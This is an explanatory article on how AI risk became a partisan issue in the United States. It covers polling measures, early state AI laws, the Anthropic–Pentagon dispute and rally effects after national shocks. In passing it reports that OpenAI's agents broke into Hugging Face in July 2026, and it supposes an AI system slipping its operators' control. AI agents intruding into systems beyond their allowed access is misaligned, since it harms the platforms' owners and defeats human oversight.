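# Partisan polarization of AI risk after a crisis

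## What it means for a risk to become partisan, and how it is measured

Partisan polarization of AI risk is a growing divide between supporters of rival political parties over how dangerous artificial intelligence (AI) is and what governments should do about it. Most of the research comes from the United States, and most of its concepts from older disputes over climate change and COVID-19. Much of the argument over AI, however, concerns something that has not happened yet. Many people who want stricter rules expect a serious accident to happen before such rules are adopted, and hope it will settle the dispute.

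In AI safety, the usual name for such an accident is a warning shot: an AI incident serious enough to alert people to a larger danger, but short of catastrophe. The hope has precedents. The Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in October 1957, and within a year Congress had passed the National Defense Education Act and was pouring money into schools and science. If a satellite could do that, surely an AI system that slipped its operators' control and did visible damage would do as much for safety. (Congress answered Sputnik by speeding up, which is awkward for anyone who wants an AI incident to slow things down.)

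Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues for halting the development of superhuman AI, think this hope is close to fantasy. In *Will there be warning shots?*, a page on the book's website, they suggest that the world may respond to an AI warning shot as it did to COVID-19. Before the pandemic, biosecurity experts worried about laboratory leaks and about gain-of-function research, which makes viruses more lethal or virulent in the lab. A leak may have started the pandemic, though researchers still argue about this, and governments did not ban the riskiest work. Yudkowsky and Soares add that the world may now be less able to deal with the problem, because it "has become more politicized."

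Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that humanity would not get a second chance against a superintelligent system, so any disaster people survive will almost certainly come from a weaker one, and people will be able to dispute what it means. If a terrorist used AI to build a bioweapon, AI companies could reply that the world needs better AI soon for pandemic defense. Yudkowsky and Soares do allow for a good outcome. Politicians who already wanted a ban on superintelligence could use a minor AI catastrophe to get one, just as officials who already wanted to topple Iraq's government used the September 11 attacks to do so.

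Most of this is an argument that people will do too little, not that they will split by party. The remark about politicization is brief, hedged, and about a single case. But it raises the possibility that an event could make a country more worried and more divided at once, which the hope does not account for.

### Fear and division are separate quantities

Issue polarization is growing distance between the parties' supporters on a particular question, such as whether the government should license large AI models. Affective polarization is dislike and distrust of the other party's supporters, whatever the issue. People can agree on every proposed AI law and still detest each other's party, so pollsters need different questions to measure each kind. For affective polarization, they often use a "feeling thermometer," on which people rate each party from 0 to 100. Affective polarization can also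 create disagreement about an issue, because voters with no opinion about licensing may oppose it when they learn that the party they dislike supports it.

Politicization is the process by which parties come to contest a question publicly, through speeches, bills and campaign advertisements. Ordinary voters may or may not follow. An identity marker is a belief that signals which group a person belongs to, so changing it hurts their standing in that group. A Republican who opposes an AI rule because it looks expensive may support a cheaper one. But a cheaper rule would do little to change her mind if opposing AI rules is part of how her friends recognize her as one of them.

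Whether a risk is partisan is also separate from how many people fear it. If 90% of Democrats and 60% of Republicans fear a technology, most of the country is afraid, but the risk is strongly partisan. If only 8% of each party fears it, few people are afraid and the parties don't differ. A warning shot could move a risk from the second state to the first, which would create the alarm safety advocates hoped for but also divide the parties.

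### The partisan gap and how an event changes it

The simplest measure is the partisan gap, the share of Democrats holding a view minus the share of Republicans holding it, in percentage points:

Partisan gap = D − R

A positive gap means that the view is more common among Democrats. To estimate the polarizing effect of an event, one compares how far each party moved:

Polarizing effect = (D after − D before) − (R after − R before)

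The effect is the partisan gap in concern after an incident minus the gap before it. Changes that are equal in both parties cancel out, so if an incident raised concern by 20 points among both Democrats and Republicans, the effect would be zero, no matter how high concern was.

Pew Research Center (2026), a polling organization, runs the best-known American survey series on AI. It asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) reports the results by party, counting independents with the party they lean toward. In 2025, 50% of Republicans were more concerned than excited, down from 59% in 2023.

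| More concerned than excited | 2023 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 46% | 51% | +5 |
| Republicans | 59% | 50% | −9 |
| Partisan gap (D − R) | −13 | +1 | +14 |
| All adults | 52% | 50% | −2 |

Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* (2025) put the earlier Republican lead at about 15 points, while Anderson and Bishop's figures imply 13 for 2023. By either figure, a large gap vanished while national concern hardly changed. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) gives national figures of 52%, 51%, 50% and 52% from 2023 to 2026, which don't show the shift between the parties.

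The formula gives +14 here even though the gap between the parties closed. Republicans were more worried at the start, and the shift was toward Democratic concern. A second shift of the same size would open a 15-point gap in the other direction. The sign of the effect therefore means little as a measure of polarization without the starting gap. When a poll finds the parties level, they may be converging, or one may be overtaking the other.

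There is some evidence for crossing, though on another question. In both 2024 and 2026, 59% of adults had little or no confidence in American companies to develop AI responsibly, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). But the share rose from 59% to 65% among Democrats and fell from 60% to 53% among Republicans, so the gap (Democrats minus Republicans) went from −1 to +12 points.

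Sampling error also grows with each subtraction. The June 2026 Pew survey of 3,488 adults had a margin of error of 1.8 points. If each party makes up about half the sample, the margin is roughly 2.5 points for one party, about 3.6 for the gap between the parties, and about 5 for the change in that gap between two such surveys. A 14-point change is well above that margin, but a four-point change after an incident would fall within it, and news outlets often report even smaller changes.

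Subtracting one party's shift in opinion from the other's isolates the effect of an event only if the gap between the parties would otherwise have stayed the same. Between the 2023 and 2025 surveys, the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican, which could by itself make Republicans more relaxed about a technology and Democrats less so. Polls taken just before and just after an incident leave less time for other causes to affect opinion, but they don't rule those causes out.

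### What can distort the gap

Differences in question wording are the most misleading problem when comparing polls, because they are easy to overlook. Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reported in October that 64% of Americans held that view, in a poll by the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research. Pew had asked about speed in February, and 63% answered "too quickly." Comparing the 64% instead with the 52% who told Pew in June that they were more concerned than excited would make it seem that concern had jumped 12 points over a summer in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

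The same error can create an apparent partisan gap. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), from September, reports that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans call the risks of AI very serious. That gap is 24 points, while Pew's in 2025 was one point. Some of the difference may be real change, but the two polls measure different things. Pew asks about the balance of feelings toward AI in daily life, and someone who expects both great benefits and disasters can answer "equally." YouGov's figure counts only people who choose "very serious," so the difference between the two gaps has no clear meaning.

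The partisan gap can reverse depending on which institution the question names. Anderson and Bishop report that in March 2025, 36% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, while 54% of Democrats and a third of Republicans trusted the European Union to do the same. Democrats' trust was therefore 18 points lower than Republicans' for the United States and about 21 points higher for the European Union.

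A gap can also widen without anyone changing their mind about AI. If 50 of 100 Democrats and 50 of 100 Republicans are worried, there is no gap. If ten worried Republicans then become Democrats and ten unworried Democrats become Republicans, perhaps over immigration or taxes, 60 Democrats and 40 Republicans are worried, a gap of 20 percentage points. Pew's published figures could include this effect because each survey groups people by their party at the time.

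Changes in who identifies as Republican probably do not account for most of the drop in Republican concern after 2023. If nobody left the party and 59% of existing members stayed concerned, newcomers with only 30% concerned would have to make up nearly a third of all Republicans to bring the overall share down to 50%. That would be a lot of newcomers in two years, though fewer would be needed if worried Republicans also left. Researchers can avoid this problem by interviewing the same people before and after an event and classifying them by the party they named the first time.

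### When people give the party's answer

Some respondents say what their party would like to hear. In research they described for Nieman Lab (2020), behavioral economists asked Democrats and Republicans to vote on the answers to factual questions about politics, and concluded that the party differences were largely a way of affirming political identity. People did this even when the vote was anonymous.

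Paying respondents for accuracy is one way to find out how much of a gap is of this kind. In *You Cannot be Serious*, Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015) asked national samples about the economy, including the unemployment rate and the size of the federal debt, in 2004 and 2008, when George W. Bush was president. They offered some respondents, chosen at random, $1 or $2 for each correct answer. They measured bias as the share of answers that erred in favor of the respondent's own party minus the share that erred against it. Without payment, these shares were 39.6% and 28.1%, a bias of 11.5 points. With payment, the bias was 6.1 points. In the 2008 survey, a third group was not paid but saw an on-screen request to be as accurate as possible, which reduced bias about as much as payment did. Bias in that survey was 9.9 points with neither, 3.8 with payment and 3.4 with the request.

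Bullock, Gerber and colleagues ran similar experiments with different questions and samples in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* (2015). According to Prior and colleagues, paying people for correct answers cut the gap between Democrats and Republicans by slightly more than half. The gap fell further when Bullock and colleagues also paid people for admitting that they did not know. So part of the original gap seems to have come from people who didn't know the answer and guessed in their party's favor, rather than from people who knew the truth and hid it. Bullock and Lenz reviewed this research in *Partisan Bias in Surveys* (2019) and concluded that party differences in answers to factual questions often do not reflect sincere, considered beliefs, but that their actual causes are hard to determine.

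Later work found a smaller effect. Matthew Graham reanalyzed 44 studies covering 242 survey questions and found that techniques meant to discourage insincere answers reduce partisan bias by about 25% on average, according to PoliSciData's summary, *Partisan 'Cheerleading' Accounts For About a Quarter of Survey Bias*. Most of the disagreement therefore remains. Prior and colleagues had called their own finding good news for democracy because it suggested that partisans can see inconvenient facts when they try. Malka and Adelman critically reviewed that interpretation in *Expressive Survey Responding* (2022), and the 25% average supports it less strongly than the early experiments did.

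The closest precedent for AI may be another study by Graham, described in PsyPost's *Expressive responding not to blame for partisan economic views after Trump win*. After the 2024 election, he offered people money for correct predictions about the economy and found no evidence of insincere responding. The economists writing for Nieman Lab likewise thought COVID-19 might be an exception to their rule. Disagreement about how dangerous AI will become is also about the future, so it would be rash to assume that a partisan gap on that question comes mostly from insincere answers.

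Paying respondents for correct answers also wouldn't work for Pew's question, since there is no correct way to feel about AI in daily life. The method does suit factual disputes after an incident, such as what the system did and whether its developer had received warnings, but those questions need careful wording too. When Prior and colleagues added President Bush's name to their questions, bias rose somewhat and the accuracy prompts lost about half their effect, though neither result was statistically conclusive. *Economic evaluations and partisan faultfinding* argues more generally that survey measures better reflect people's underlying circumstances before they become strongly politicized. By that reasoning, the most useful polls about an AI incident are those taken in the first days, before party leaders have told their supporters what to think of it.

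## How AI acquired party associations before the 2026 incident

American politicians had been giving their supporters cues about AI for years before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. An elite cue is a public statement or act by a party leader or other prominent figure from which supporters infer what to think. The cues on AI were plentiful but inconsistent. Democrats and Republicans were 64 points apart in a March 2026 poll on whether to side with an AI company against the defense secretary, but five points apart in a poll around the start of June on whether AI was advancing too quickly.

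### Why some early state laws divided the parties

Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, studied AI lawmaking in American states between 2019 and 2022, when few legislators had firm views on the subject. They argue that a new issue turns partisan when some feature of the debate, which they call a partisan trigger, activates loyalties that legislators already have. One trigger is the definition of the problem. Legislators may see hiring software as a threat to applicants' privacy or as a source of racial discrimination. Another is the policy tool, which might be a notice to applicants or a duty to report data to the state. The stakeholders who testify can also be a trigger, and so can a bill's policy area, since insurance, policing and schools each have their own long-standing disputes.

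Their four case studies cover five votes, which range from unanimity to a straight party split.

| Law | What it regulated | What it required | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho, 2019 | Software that rates the risk of releasing defendants before trial | Public access to the tool's workings | Unanimous |
| Illinois, 2019 | AI review of video job interviews | Notice and consent | Bipartisan |
| Illinois, 2021 | AI that alone decides who gets an in-person interview | Reporting applicants' race to the state | A small group of Republicans opposed |
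| Colorado, 2021 | Insurers' use of AI | Self-testing and self-reporting | Party line |
| Colorado, 2022 | Facial recognition in policing and schools | A pause on new purchases, plus interim rules | Republicans split |

The Idaho bill first required developers to show that their software was free of bias. One legislator denied that the bias existed, and a spokesman for criminal defense lawyers objected that cash bail was the real unfairness. The sponsor, a Republican named Chaney, and his allies then dropped the requirement and argued instead that the software was a "black box" because nobody could tell how much weight it gave to each fact about a defendant. The bill had only narrowly cleared its committee, but it later passed unanimously.

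Support from the established bail insurance industry also helped Idaho's bill become law. Risk-rating software threatens the insurers' business because courts may use it to release people without bail, and their trade group helped draft the bill. In the survey of legislators that accompanied the case studies, Republicans placed more importance than Democrats on listening to private companies, and in Idaho, doing what the insurers wanted meant voting for regulation.

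Political scientists use the term "policy subsystem" for the officials, lobbyists and habitual arguments that surround an area such as insurance or policing. AI touches many of these areas and at first belonged to none, so a bill's supporters could choose which one to place it in. Jacobson and colleagues call this "subsystem shopping." Chaney presented his bill as a matter of government and technology more than of criminal justice. A representative of the American Civil Liberties Union then told legislators about a lawsuit over Idaho's use of algorithms in Medicaid decisions, and some who had opposed the bill became interested. The incident had, on a small scale, the effect people hope a warning shot will have, but the problem was local and easy to understand, and Republicans dominated the legislature anyway.

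Colorado's 2022 law was much stricter than its 2021 insurance law. It stopped police and schools from buying facial recognition systems, while the 2021 law relied on companies to test themselves and had no enforcement provisions. Yet more Republicans voted for the 2022 law, so strictness alone can't explain the votes. Ten insurance associations and two chambers of commerce opposed the 2021 bill or asked for radical changes, while twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it. No academics testified. In 2022, six academics testified, all in favor, and only two witnesses opposed the bill, one of them from Clearview AI, a facial recognition company with little lobbying experience.

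The witnesses may not have made the difference, because the two bills also differed in problem, tool and policy area. Five votes in three states are too few to separate the effects of four triggers. Jacobson and colleagues also studied only laws that passed. If party conflict stopped other AI bills from passing, leaving them out makes early AI politics look more harmonious than it was.

They suspect that some of the agreement was a "pseudo-consensus," in which Republicans accepted a light rule because it imposed little burden and implicitly approved the use of AI, while Democrats accepted it as a first step toward a stronger one. Illinois fits this well. Both parties supported telling applicants about the software in 2019, but Democrats lost some Republican support two years later when they sought data on race.

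### What officials thought of the risks and the remedies

The survey half of the study is much weaker. In December 2021 Jacobson and colleagues emailed 7,355 state legislators, and 129 offices took part, a response rate of just under 2%. About 76% of the Democrats and 70% of the Republicans called AI's social and ethical risks a major concern. They disagreed more about remedies, with 67% of the Democrats but 38% of the Republicans preferring formal government regulation to looser oversight.

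About 43 of the respondents were Democrats and 84 were Republicans. Even if they were a random sample, the margin of error on a difference between the parties would be around 16 points. The true gap in concern could therefore be 20 points instead of the six measured, or the other party could be slightly more concerned. The survey can detect large divisions, such as the one over police use of AI, where 51% of Democrats and 18% of Republicans thought the risks outweighed the benefits. Its sample is too small to establish its more interesting result, that the parties agreed.

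The respondents were also not a random sample. None were from California or Texas. They resembled state legislators as a whole in sex and length of service, but 65% were Republicans, compared with 54% of all legislators. People who answer an email about AI policy are probably more interested in AI than those who don't, and the researchers had no way to check for that.

Better evidence comes from *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), which reports surveys of 524 elected officials in counties, towns and cities in spring 2022 and another 504 a year later. Party hardly predicted what these officials expected AI to do. Republicans were slightly less hopeful about its effects on physical health and quality of life, but the researchers found no statistically significant difference between the parties on the other impacts, including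 surveillance, jobs and misinformation. Officials' views did differ by party on 13 of the 15 policy proposals. Stricter data privacy rules were one of the two exceptions, which fits the bipartisan support for privacy in the state legislatures.

Some of the 13 policies, including higher corporate taxes, a stronger safety net and a universal basic income, divided the parties long before anyone connected them with AI. A Republican's opposition to a basic income is therefore weak evidence of their views on AI. But the officials also differed by party over rules to make AI systems safe, robust and fair, and over whether government should regulate AI at all.

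ChatGPT was released between the two surveys, so comparing them gives a rough test of the effect of a burst of public attention. Support for regulating AI rose from 75% to 84% among Democrats and from 43% to 68% among Republicans. The partisan gap fell from 32 points to 16, a polarizing effect of −16. This gives some hope that a shock will unite people, but the evidence is not very solid, because Hatz and colleagues surveyed different officials each year and the difference between the two parties' shifts was not statistically significant.

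### The Republican split

Republican leaders' cues changed in 2025. Vice President JD Vance opened a speech at an international AI summit in Paris that February by saying he had not come to talk about AI safety, and the administration later removed "safety" from the name of the government's AI testing institute. In December, President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. He directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose rules his administration judged too burdensome. He singled out only one state law, Colorado's 2024 act against discrimination by algorithms. Defining the problem with AI as discrimination had already split Colorado's legislators in 2021.

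But many Republicans did not want Washington to stop the states from regulating AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri joined a Democrat, Richard Blumenthal, in proposing mandatory federal testing of the most advanced AI systems. Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, called the attempt to override the states a subsidy to big technology companies and promoted his own AI rules. The party's allies in the industry opposed these Republicans, including David Sacks, the venture capitalist who advised Trump on AI.

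Republican voters could find two positions on AI within their party. Some Republicans saw AI rules as red tape that would help China, while others saw AI companies as the same Silicon Valley firms that conservatives had complained about for years. The president was using federal power to stop Republican states from setting their own AI rules, so the usual assumption that Democrats favor regulation and Republicans oppose it was a poor guide.

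### Trust in the government and in AI companies

By early 2026, the change of president had reversed partisan opinion on at least one question. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) gives the share of adults with little or no confidence that the government will regulate AI effectively.

| Little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI | 2024 | February 2026 | Change |
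|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 54% | 74% | +20 |
| Republicans | 70% | 61% | −9 |
| Partisan gap (D − R) | −16 | +13 | +29 |
| All adults | 62% | 67% | +5 |

The gap on companies moved in the same direction, but by only 13 points. The change of administration probably explains most of the 29-point swing. A Democrat who trusted the Biden administration to regulate AI had little reason to trust one that planned to challenge state AI laws in court. This distrust matters because the federal government would be the main source of information and remedies in a crisis, and three-quarters of Democrats already doubted that it could regulate AI.

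AI companies' reputations also shifted. Axios (2026) reported that in its annual poll with the Harris Poll, OpenAI's reputation score was one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. (These are points on a reputation scale, not percentage points.) Axios put the average gap among the ten best-rated companies at 2.3 points. Nvidia, Meta, TikTok and X also had widening gaps. John Gerzema, who runs the Harris Poll, said that big technology companies had leaned left for a decade and that the AI firms had now moved right, except for Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude. Anthropic's gap was one point.

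Some coverage overstated the partisan divide. The Washington Times (2026) wrote that Democrats had "almost no favorable view" of AI companies, but in the same poll 35% of Democrats said their opinion of AI had improved over the past year, modestly fewer than the 44% of Republicans who said the same.

The method is also a reason for some caution. According to Axios, about 325 people rated each company, so a one-point gap between parties means little, although a 12-point gap is probably more than chance. Harris also changed its scoring formula in 2026. Overall scores differed by only 0.1 points on average, but the gaps between parties could have changed more. Harris collected the ratings between February 13 and March 3, so most probably came in before the president attacked Anthropic.

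### The fight over Anthropic

On February 27, 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. As O'Brien and Toropin reported in *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech* (2026), the company had asked the Pentagon to promise not to use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon insisted on unrestricted use. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government usually applies to foreign adversaries.

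Trump described the contract dispute in partisan terms. He called Anthropic "Leftwing nut jobs" and, in a post that The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quoted, a "radical left, woke company." Leading Democrats defended the company. Senator Mark Warner questioned whether politics was driving national security decisions. Representative Don Beyer told NOTUS, a political news outlet, that the episode was an opening for Democrats to argue that big technology companies shouldn't trust Republicans. He also accused Trump and Hegseth of attacking the right to private property. The industry itself was split. Elon Musk sided with the administration, while Sam Altman, chief executive of Anthropic's rival OpenAI, sided with Anthropic.

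*Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) reports a Morning Consult survey from February 25, before the order, for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank. Among people who knew about the dispute, 57% of Democrats and 39% of Republicans thought that penalizing Anthropic would be government overreach, a gap of 18 points. Republicans were close to evenly divided, with 44% calling penalties necessary for national security. Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026) asked registered voters in the second week of March, after the order, whether they sided with Anthropic or with Hegseth. Among Democrats, 78% sided with Anthropic, compared with 14% of Republicans, a gap of 64 points.

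The polls can't establish that Trump's insults opened up a 46-point gap in two weeks. The first result leaves out everyone who hadn't heard of the dispute, and more than half of the sample had heard little or nothing. The second poll described the dispute to everyone and named Hegseth. Naming a party's politician in a question may encourage partisan answers, as Prior and colleagues tentatively found with George W. Bush. Republicans probably moved toward the administration, but these two surveys can't show how far.

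Republicans were much closer to Anthropic's position when pollsters left the company out of the question. In the February survey, 81% of each party said a human should always make the final decision to use lethal force, and 71% of Republicans agreed that using AI to monitor Americans without a warrant violates the Constitution. But while 65% of Republicans said technology companies have a responsibility to limit how people use their products, only 43% said companies should be allowed to do so when the alternative was giving the military full access. Republicans were still wary of government surveillance after Trump's order, at least on a question that did not concern AI. The advocacy group Demand Progress (2026) reported a poll from early March in which only 17% of Republicans wanted Congress to renew certain surveillance powers without reforms.

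General unease about AI stayed bipartisan too. In an Economist/YouGov poll from the start of June, 71% of Democrats, 66% of Republicans and 59% of independents said that AI was advancing too quickly (YouGov, *Trump's base keeps shrinking, plus polls on AI, Ebola, and more*). Party associations had formed around a company and the government's powers over it, but hardly at all around the pace of AI.

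### Ideology and AI in other countries

Survey evidence from seven countries suggests that AI's party associations do not follow from the nature of the technology. In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026, *Governing Artificial Intelligence*) surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each person saw nine pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI and chose the better one in each pair. The proposals varied at random in their aim (safety or innovation), who would write the rules (governments or technology firms) and whether the rules would be national or international. Respondents were about 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it aimed at safety rather than innovation.

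People who saw AI as a risk to society favored safety more strongly and were more supportive of regulation in general. Ideology had no significant effect on this general support. Lundgren and Tallberg had predicted that people on the left would be more likely to want governments rather than companies to write the rules, but they found only modest differences. This is surprising if the choice of policy tool triggers partisan reactions, since few questions divide left and right more reliably than whether to trust the state or business. Most of these respondents may not yet have heard their own politicians argue about AI regulation.

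Expert arguments about AI also lack an obvious left and right side. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to analyze the reasoning of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast. It found that those who disagreed about whether AI could destroy humanity differed mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about cause and effect. Neither party has a natural position on how quickly AI will improve or whether people could recover from a serious failure.

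Lundgren and Tallberg's seven-country study gives good reason to doubt that AI regulation splits left from right everywhere, but it can't rule out a party divide in any particular country. They report the effect of ideology for all the countries together, including the United States, so opposite patterns in two countries could cancel out. They also measured ideology by asking about income equality, public ownership and the responsibilities of government. An American can hold moderate views on all three and still take every cue from one party, and "left" and "right" mean something different in China.

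Lundgren and Tallberg compare AI with nuclear energy, where public preferences about regulation have been highly sensitive to perceived risk and dramatic events. If AI is similar, a frightening incident could raise support for regulation on both the left and the right, at least in countries where politicians have not already made AI a partisan issue.

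## Why a shock unites the public at first, and why the unity fades

If a frightening AI incident raised support for regulation on both the left and the right, the agreement might not last long. Political scientists have studied bursts of national unity for more than fifty years. Most of their evidence comes from wars and attacks, and much of it concerns the US president's approval rating.

A rally effect is a short-lived rise in support for leaders or institutions after a national shock. The political scientist John Mueller proposed the idea in *Presidential Popularity from Truman to Johnson* (1970) and developed it in a 1973 book. *Anatomy of a Rally Effect* (Hetherington and Nelson, 2003) explains that, for Mueller, the event had to be international, involve the United States and particularly the president directly, and be "specific, dramatic, and sharply focused." His examples included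 military interventions, summit meetings with Soviet leaders and the launch of Sputnik. Bad news seemed to raise approval about as much as good news did.

Richard Brody later checked Mueller's list against more presidencies. More than three-quarters of 45 sudden interventions, major diplomatic actions and dramatic technological developments produced rallies, but summits and turning points in existing wars lowered approval as often as they raised it. However, Morris (2026), in *I graphed every president's approval rating during "rally around the flag" events*, found only three conflicts since the Second World War with clear double-digit bounces in net approval, which is approval minus disapproval. Seo and Horiuchi (2022), in *Natural Experiments of the Rally 'Round the Flag Effects Using Worldwide Surveys*, found that 46 military disputes lowered approval of leaders in 27 countries on average.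 Morris counted only large bounces, which may explain some of the difference from Brody's count, but Seo and Horiuchi's result is hard to reconcile with the idea that rallies are automatic.

### Patriotism, or an opposition that keeps quiet

One explanation is that in a crisis, patriotism leads people to see the president as a symbol of the nation instead of a party politician. Hetherington and Nelson think the American constitution encourages this, because it gives one person the jobs that Britain divides between a prime minister and a monarch.

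Brody thought patriotism explained too little about why the public rallies behind a president. President Johnson got no rally when North Korea seized the navy ship Pueblo in 1968, but President Ford got one when Cambodian forces seized the merchant ship Mayaguez in 1975. He argued that rallies happen when opposition leaders, mostly in Congress, say nothing or offer cautious support. Journalists then have no criticism to report, and the public infers that the president is doing well.

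These accounts differ about when the unity should end. If it comes from patriotism, it should fade as the danger recedes and people go back to judging the president on jobs and prices, whatever the opposition does. If it depends on opposition leaders staying silent, it should end when they start to criticize, which could be two days or a year after the event.

The opposition's silence may be a result of the rally, which is a problem for Brody's explanation. The day after Iranians took American hostages in 1979, John Connally, a Republican running for president, criticized President Carter. The public reaction was so hostile that Connally reversed himself and called on everyone to rally behind Carter. Democratic leaders had a similar experience in 1983 when they criticized President Reagan's invasion of Grenada. Hetherington and Nelson also explain the puzzle of the two ships by pointing out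 that Ford sent in the Marines and Johnson did not. They conclude that patriotism does more to start a rally, while the opposition's restraint does more to prolong it. Results matter too, since Carter's approval fell steeply once his efforts to free the hostages failed.

### George W. Bush after September 11

The largest rally on record followed the attacks of September 11, 2001. The polling company Gallup had Bush's approval at 51% just before the attacks, 86% a few days after them and 90% on September 21–22. Republicans had little room to rise, so most of the new support came from Democrats and independents. These are Hetherington and Nelson's figures by party:

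| Approve of Bush | August 2001 | September 21, 2001 | Early October 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 28% | 84% | 45% |
| Republicans | 89% | 98% | 95% |
| Partisan gap (D − R) | −61 | −14 | −50 |

The partisan gap in Bush's approval shrank by 47 points in about six weeks, then widened again by 36 points over the next year. Democrats accounted for almost all of the change in both directions. Gallup's *Bush's Job Approval Rating at 76%* (2002) describes the same pattern at the halfway point, when Republican approval was still in the mid-90s.

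Democratic leaders mostly kept supporting Bush's conduct of the war on terrorism but attacked him on energy, corporate scandals and the economy. Voters' attention also shifted. Moore (2003), in *Bush Approval Drops Below 60% for First Time Since 9/11*, attributed much of the decline in Bush's approval to the economy and a further drop in January 2003 to North Korea's nuclear program.

In an ABC News poll from January 2002, 69% of people said they trusted the government always or most of the time when the question mentioned national security and terrorism, but 38% did when it mentioned matters such as health care and education. For a while, people were judging the government on the one job where they thought it was doing well, more than changing their minds about it in general.

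General trust in government faded faster than approval of Bush. It jumped from 30% to 64% after the September 11 attacks, but fell to 49% by December 2001 and was close to its old level by July 2002. The attacks also did not raise the share of Americans calling themselves Republicans, which was 32% both the month before and just after.

### How long half the jump lasts

A simple model treats the extra support as something that decays at a constant rate:

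support(t) = baseline + jump × e^(−t/τ)

Here t is the time since the peak, the baseline is support before the shock, and the jump is the rise from baseline to peak. A larger value of the constant τ (tau) means a slower decline. Half the jump is gone when e^(−t/τ) equals one half, which happens at t = τ × ln 2, or about 0.69τ.

Gallup (2003) published the full series of Bush's approval ratings, with 57 polls from the 90% peak to mid-January 2003. With a baseline of 51% and a jump of 39 points, the best-fitting τ is about 62 weeks. On this curve, half the jump is gone after 43 weeks, in July 2002, when approval is at 70.5%.

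| Poll | Weeks since peak | Curve | Gallup |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 14–16, 2001 | 12 | 83% | 86% |
| April 5–7, 2002 | 28 | 76% | 76% |
| July 22–24, 2002 | 43 | 70% | 69% |
| September 20–22, 2002 | 52 | 68% | 66% |
| January 13–16, 2003 | 69 | 64% | 61% |

A legislature that wanted to act while at least half the extra support remained would have had about ten months. That estimate uses a baseline of 51%, Bush's lowest rating before the attacks. His rating was around 55% for most of that summer, and with 55% as the baseline, τ falls to about 53 weeks and the half-life to about 37 weeks.

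The model's curve also has slightly the wrong shape. An exponential curve falls fastest at the start, but Bush's approval hardly moved for three months, so most polls are above the curve until July 2002 and below it afterward. Gallup's *Bush Approval Ratings One Year After the Peak* (2002) describes a fairly steady loss of six points every three months, which is closer to a straight line. We would expect the slow start if the opposition's restraint was holding the rating up.

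Bush's rally also lasted unusually long. Gallup reported that he stayed within five points of his peak for 16 weeks, while earlier presidents with rallies typically did so for one to four. If a president gains 18 points, as Bush's father did at the start of the 1991 Gulf War, and loses the first five in four weeks, the same formula implies that half the jump is gone in eight or nine weeks. If he loses the first five in one week, half is gone in about two. An older model, from Kernell's *Explaining Presidential Popularity*, also implies a faster decline than the 2001 curve, because it gave each rally a value that shrank to zero over five months.

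Congress can still pass major laws after more than half of the extra support is gone. It passed the Patriot Act within seven weeks of the attacks, when nearly all the extra support remained, but it created the Department of Homeland Security in November 2002, when, according to the curve, a little over a third was left. The formula is better for estimating how quickly a president's personal advantage shrinks than for predicting when a bill can no longer pass.

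### The pandemic rallies of 2020

COVID-19 is a closer precedent for an AI accident than September 11 is, because no foreign army was behind the pandemic. The rise in Donald Trump's approval was small. Gallup put it at 44% in the first half of March 2020. It reached 49% in the middle of the month and fell to 43% in the first half of April (Gallup 2020). The gain disappeared in about four weeks, too quickly to fit a meaningful τ. It was also partly a return to an earlier level, because his approval had reached 49% in February, around the time the Senate acquitted him in his impeachment trial.

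Other measures show rises of different sizes. In PRRI's *As Coronavirus Pandemic Spreads, President Trump's Favorability Increases* (2020), the share of people who viewed Trump favorably rose from 40% in February to 49% in March. In April, the rating was back near its 2019 level among most demographic groups, according to PRRI's *President Trump's Favorability Ratings Recede from March's Peak* (2020). *Corona Politics* (Herrera, Konradt and colleagues, 2020) averaged many polls and found a rise of only one point over four weeks, from 41.5% to 42.5%.

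The 2020 rally differed from the 2001 one mainly among the other party's voters. By Gallup's figures, 13% of Democrats approved of Trump at the height of his rally, while 84% had approved of Bush at the height of his. A president's own supporters mostly approve of him already, so a large rally has to come from the other party's voters, and in 2020 very few of them were open to approving of Trump.

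Most other leaders did better. Herrera and colleagues found in weekly polls from 35 countries that approval rose strongly in the first four weeks after a country's hundredth recorded Covid case, whatever the government's policy. After 13 weeks, approval was still about seven points above its old level in countries where infections grew slowly, but it had returned to that level where they grew quickly. Australia's prime minister gained 31 points from February to July. Rising cases hurt a government only if its restrictions were loose, so voters seem to have supported their governments at first and then judged them on how they handled the outbreak.

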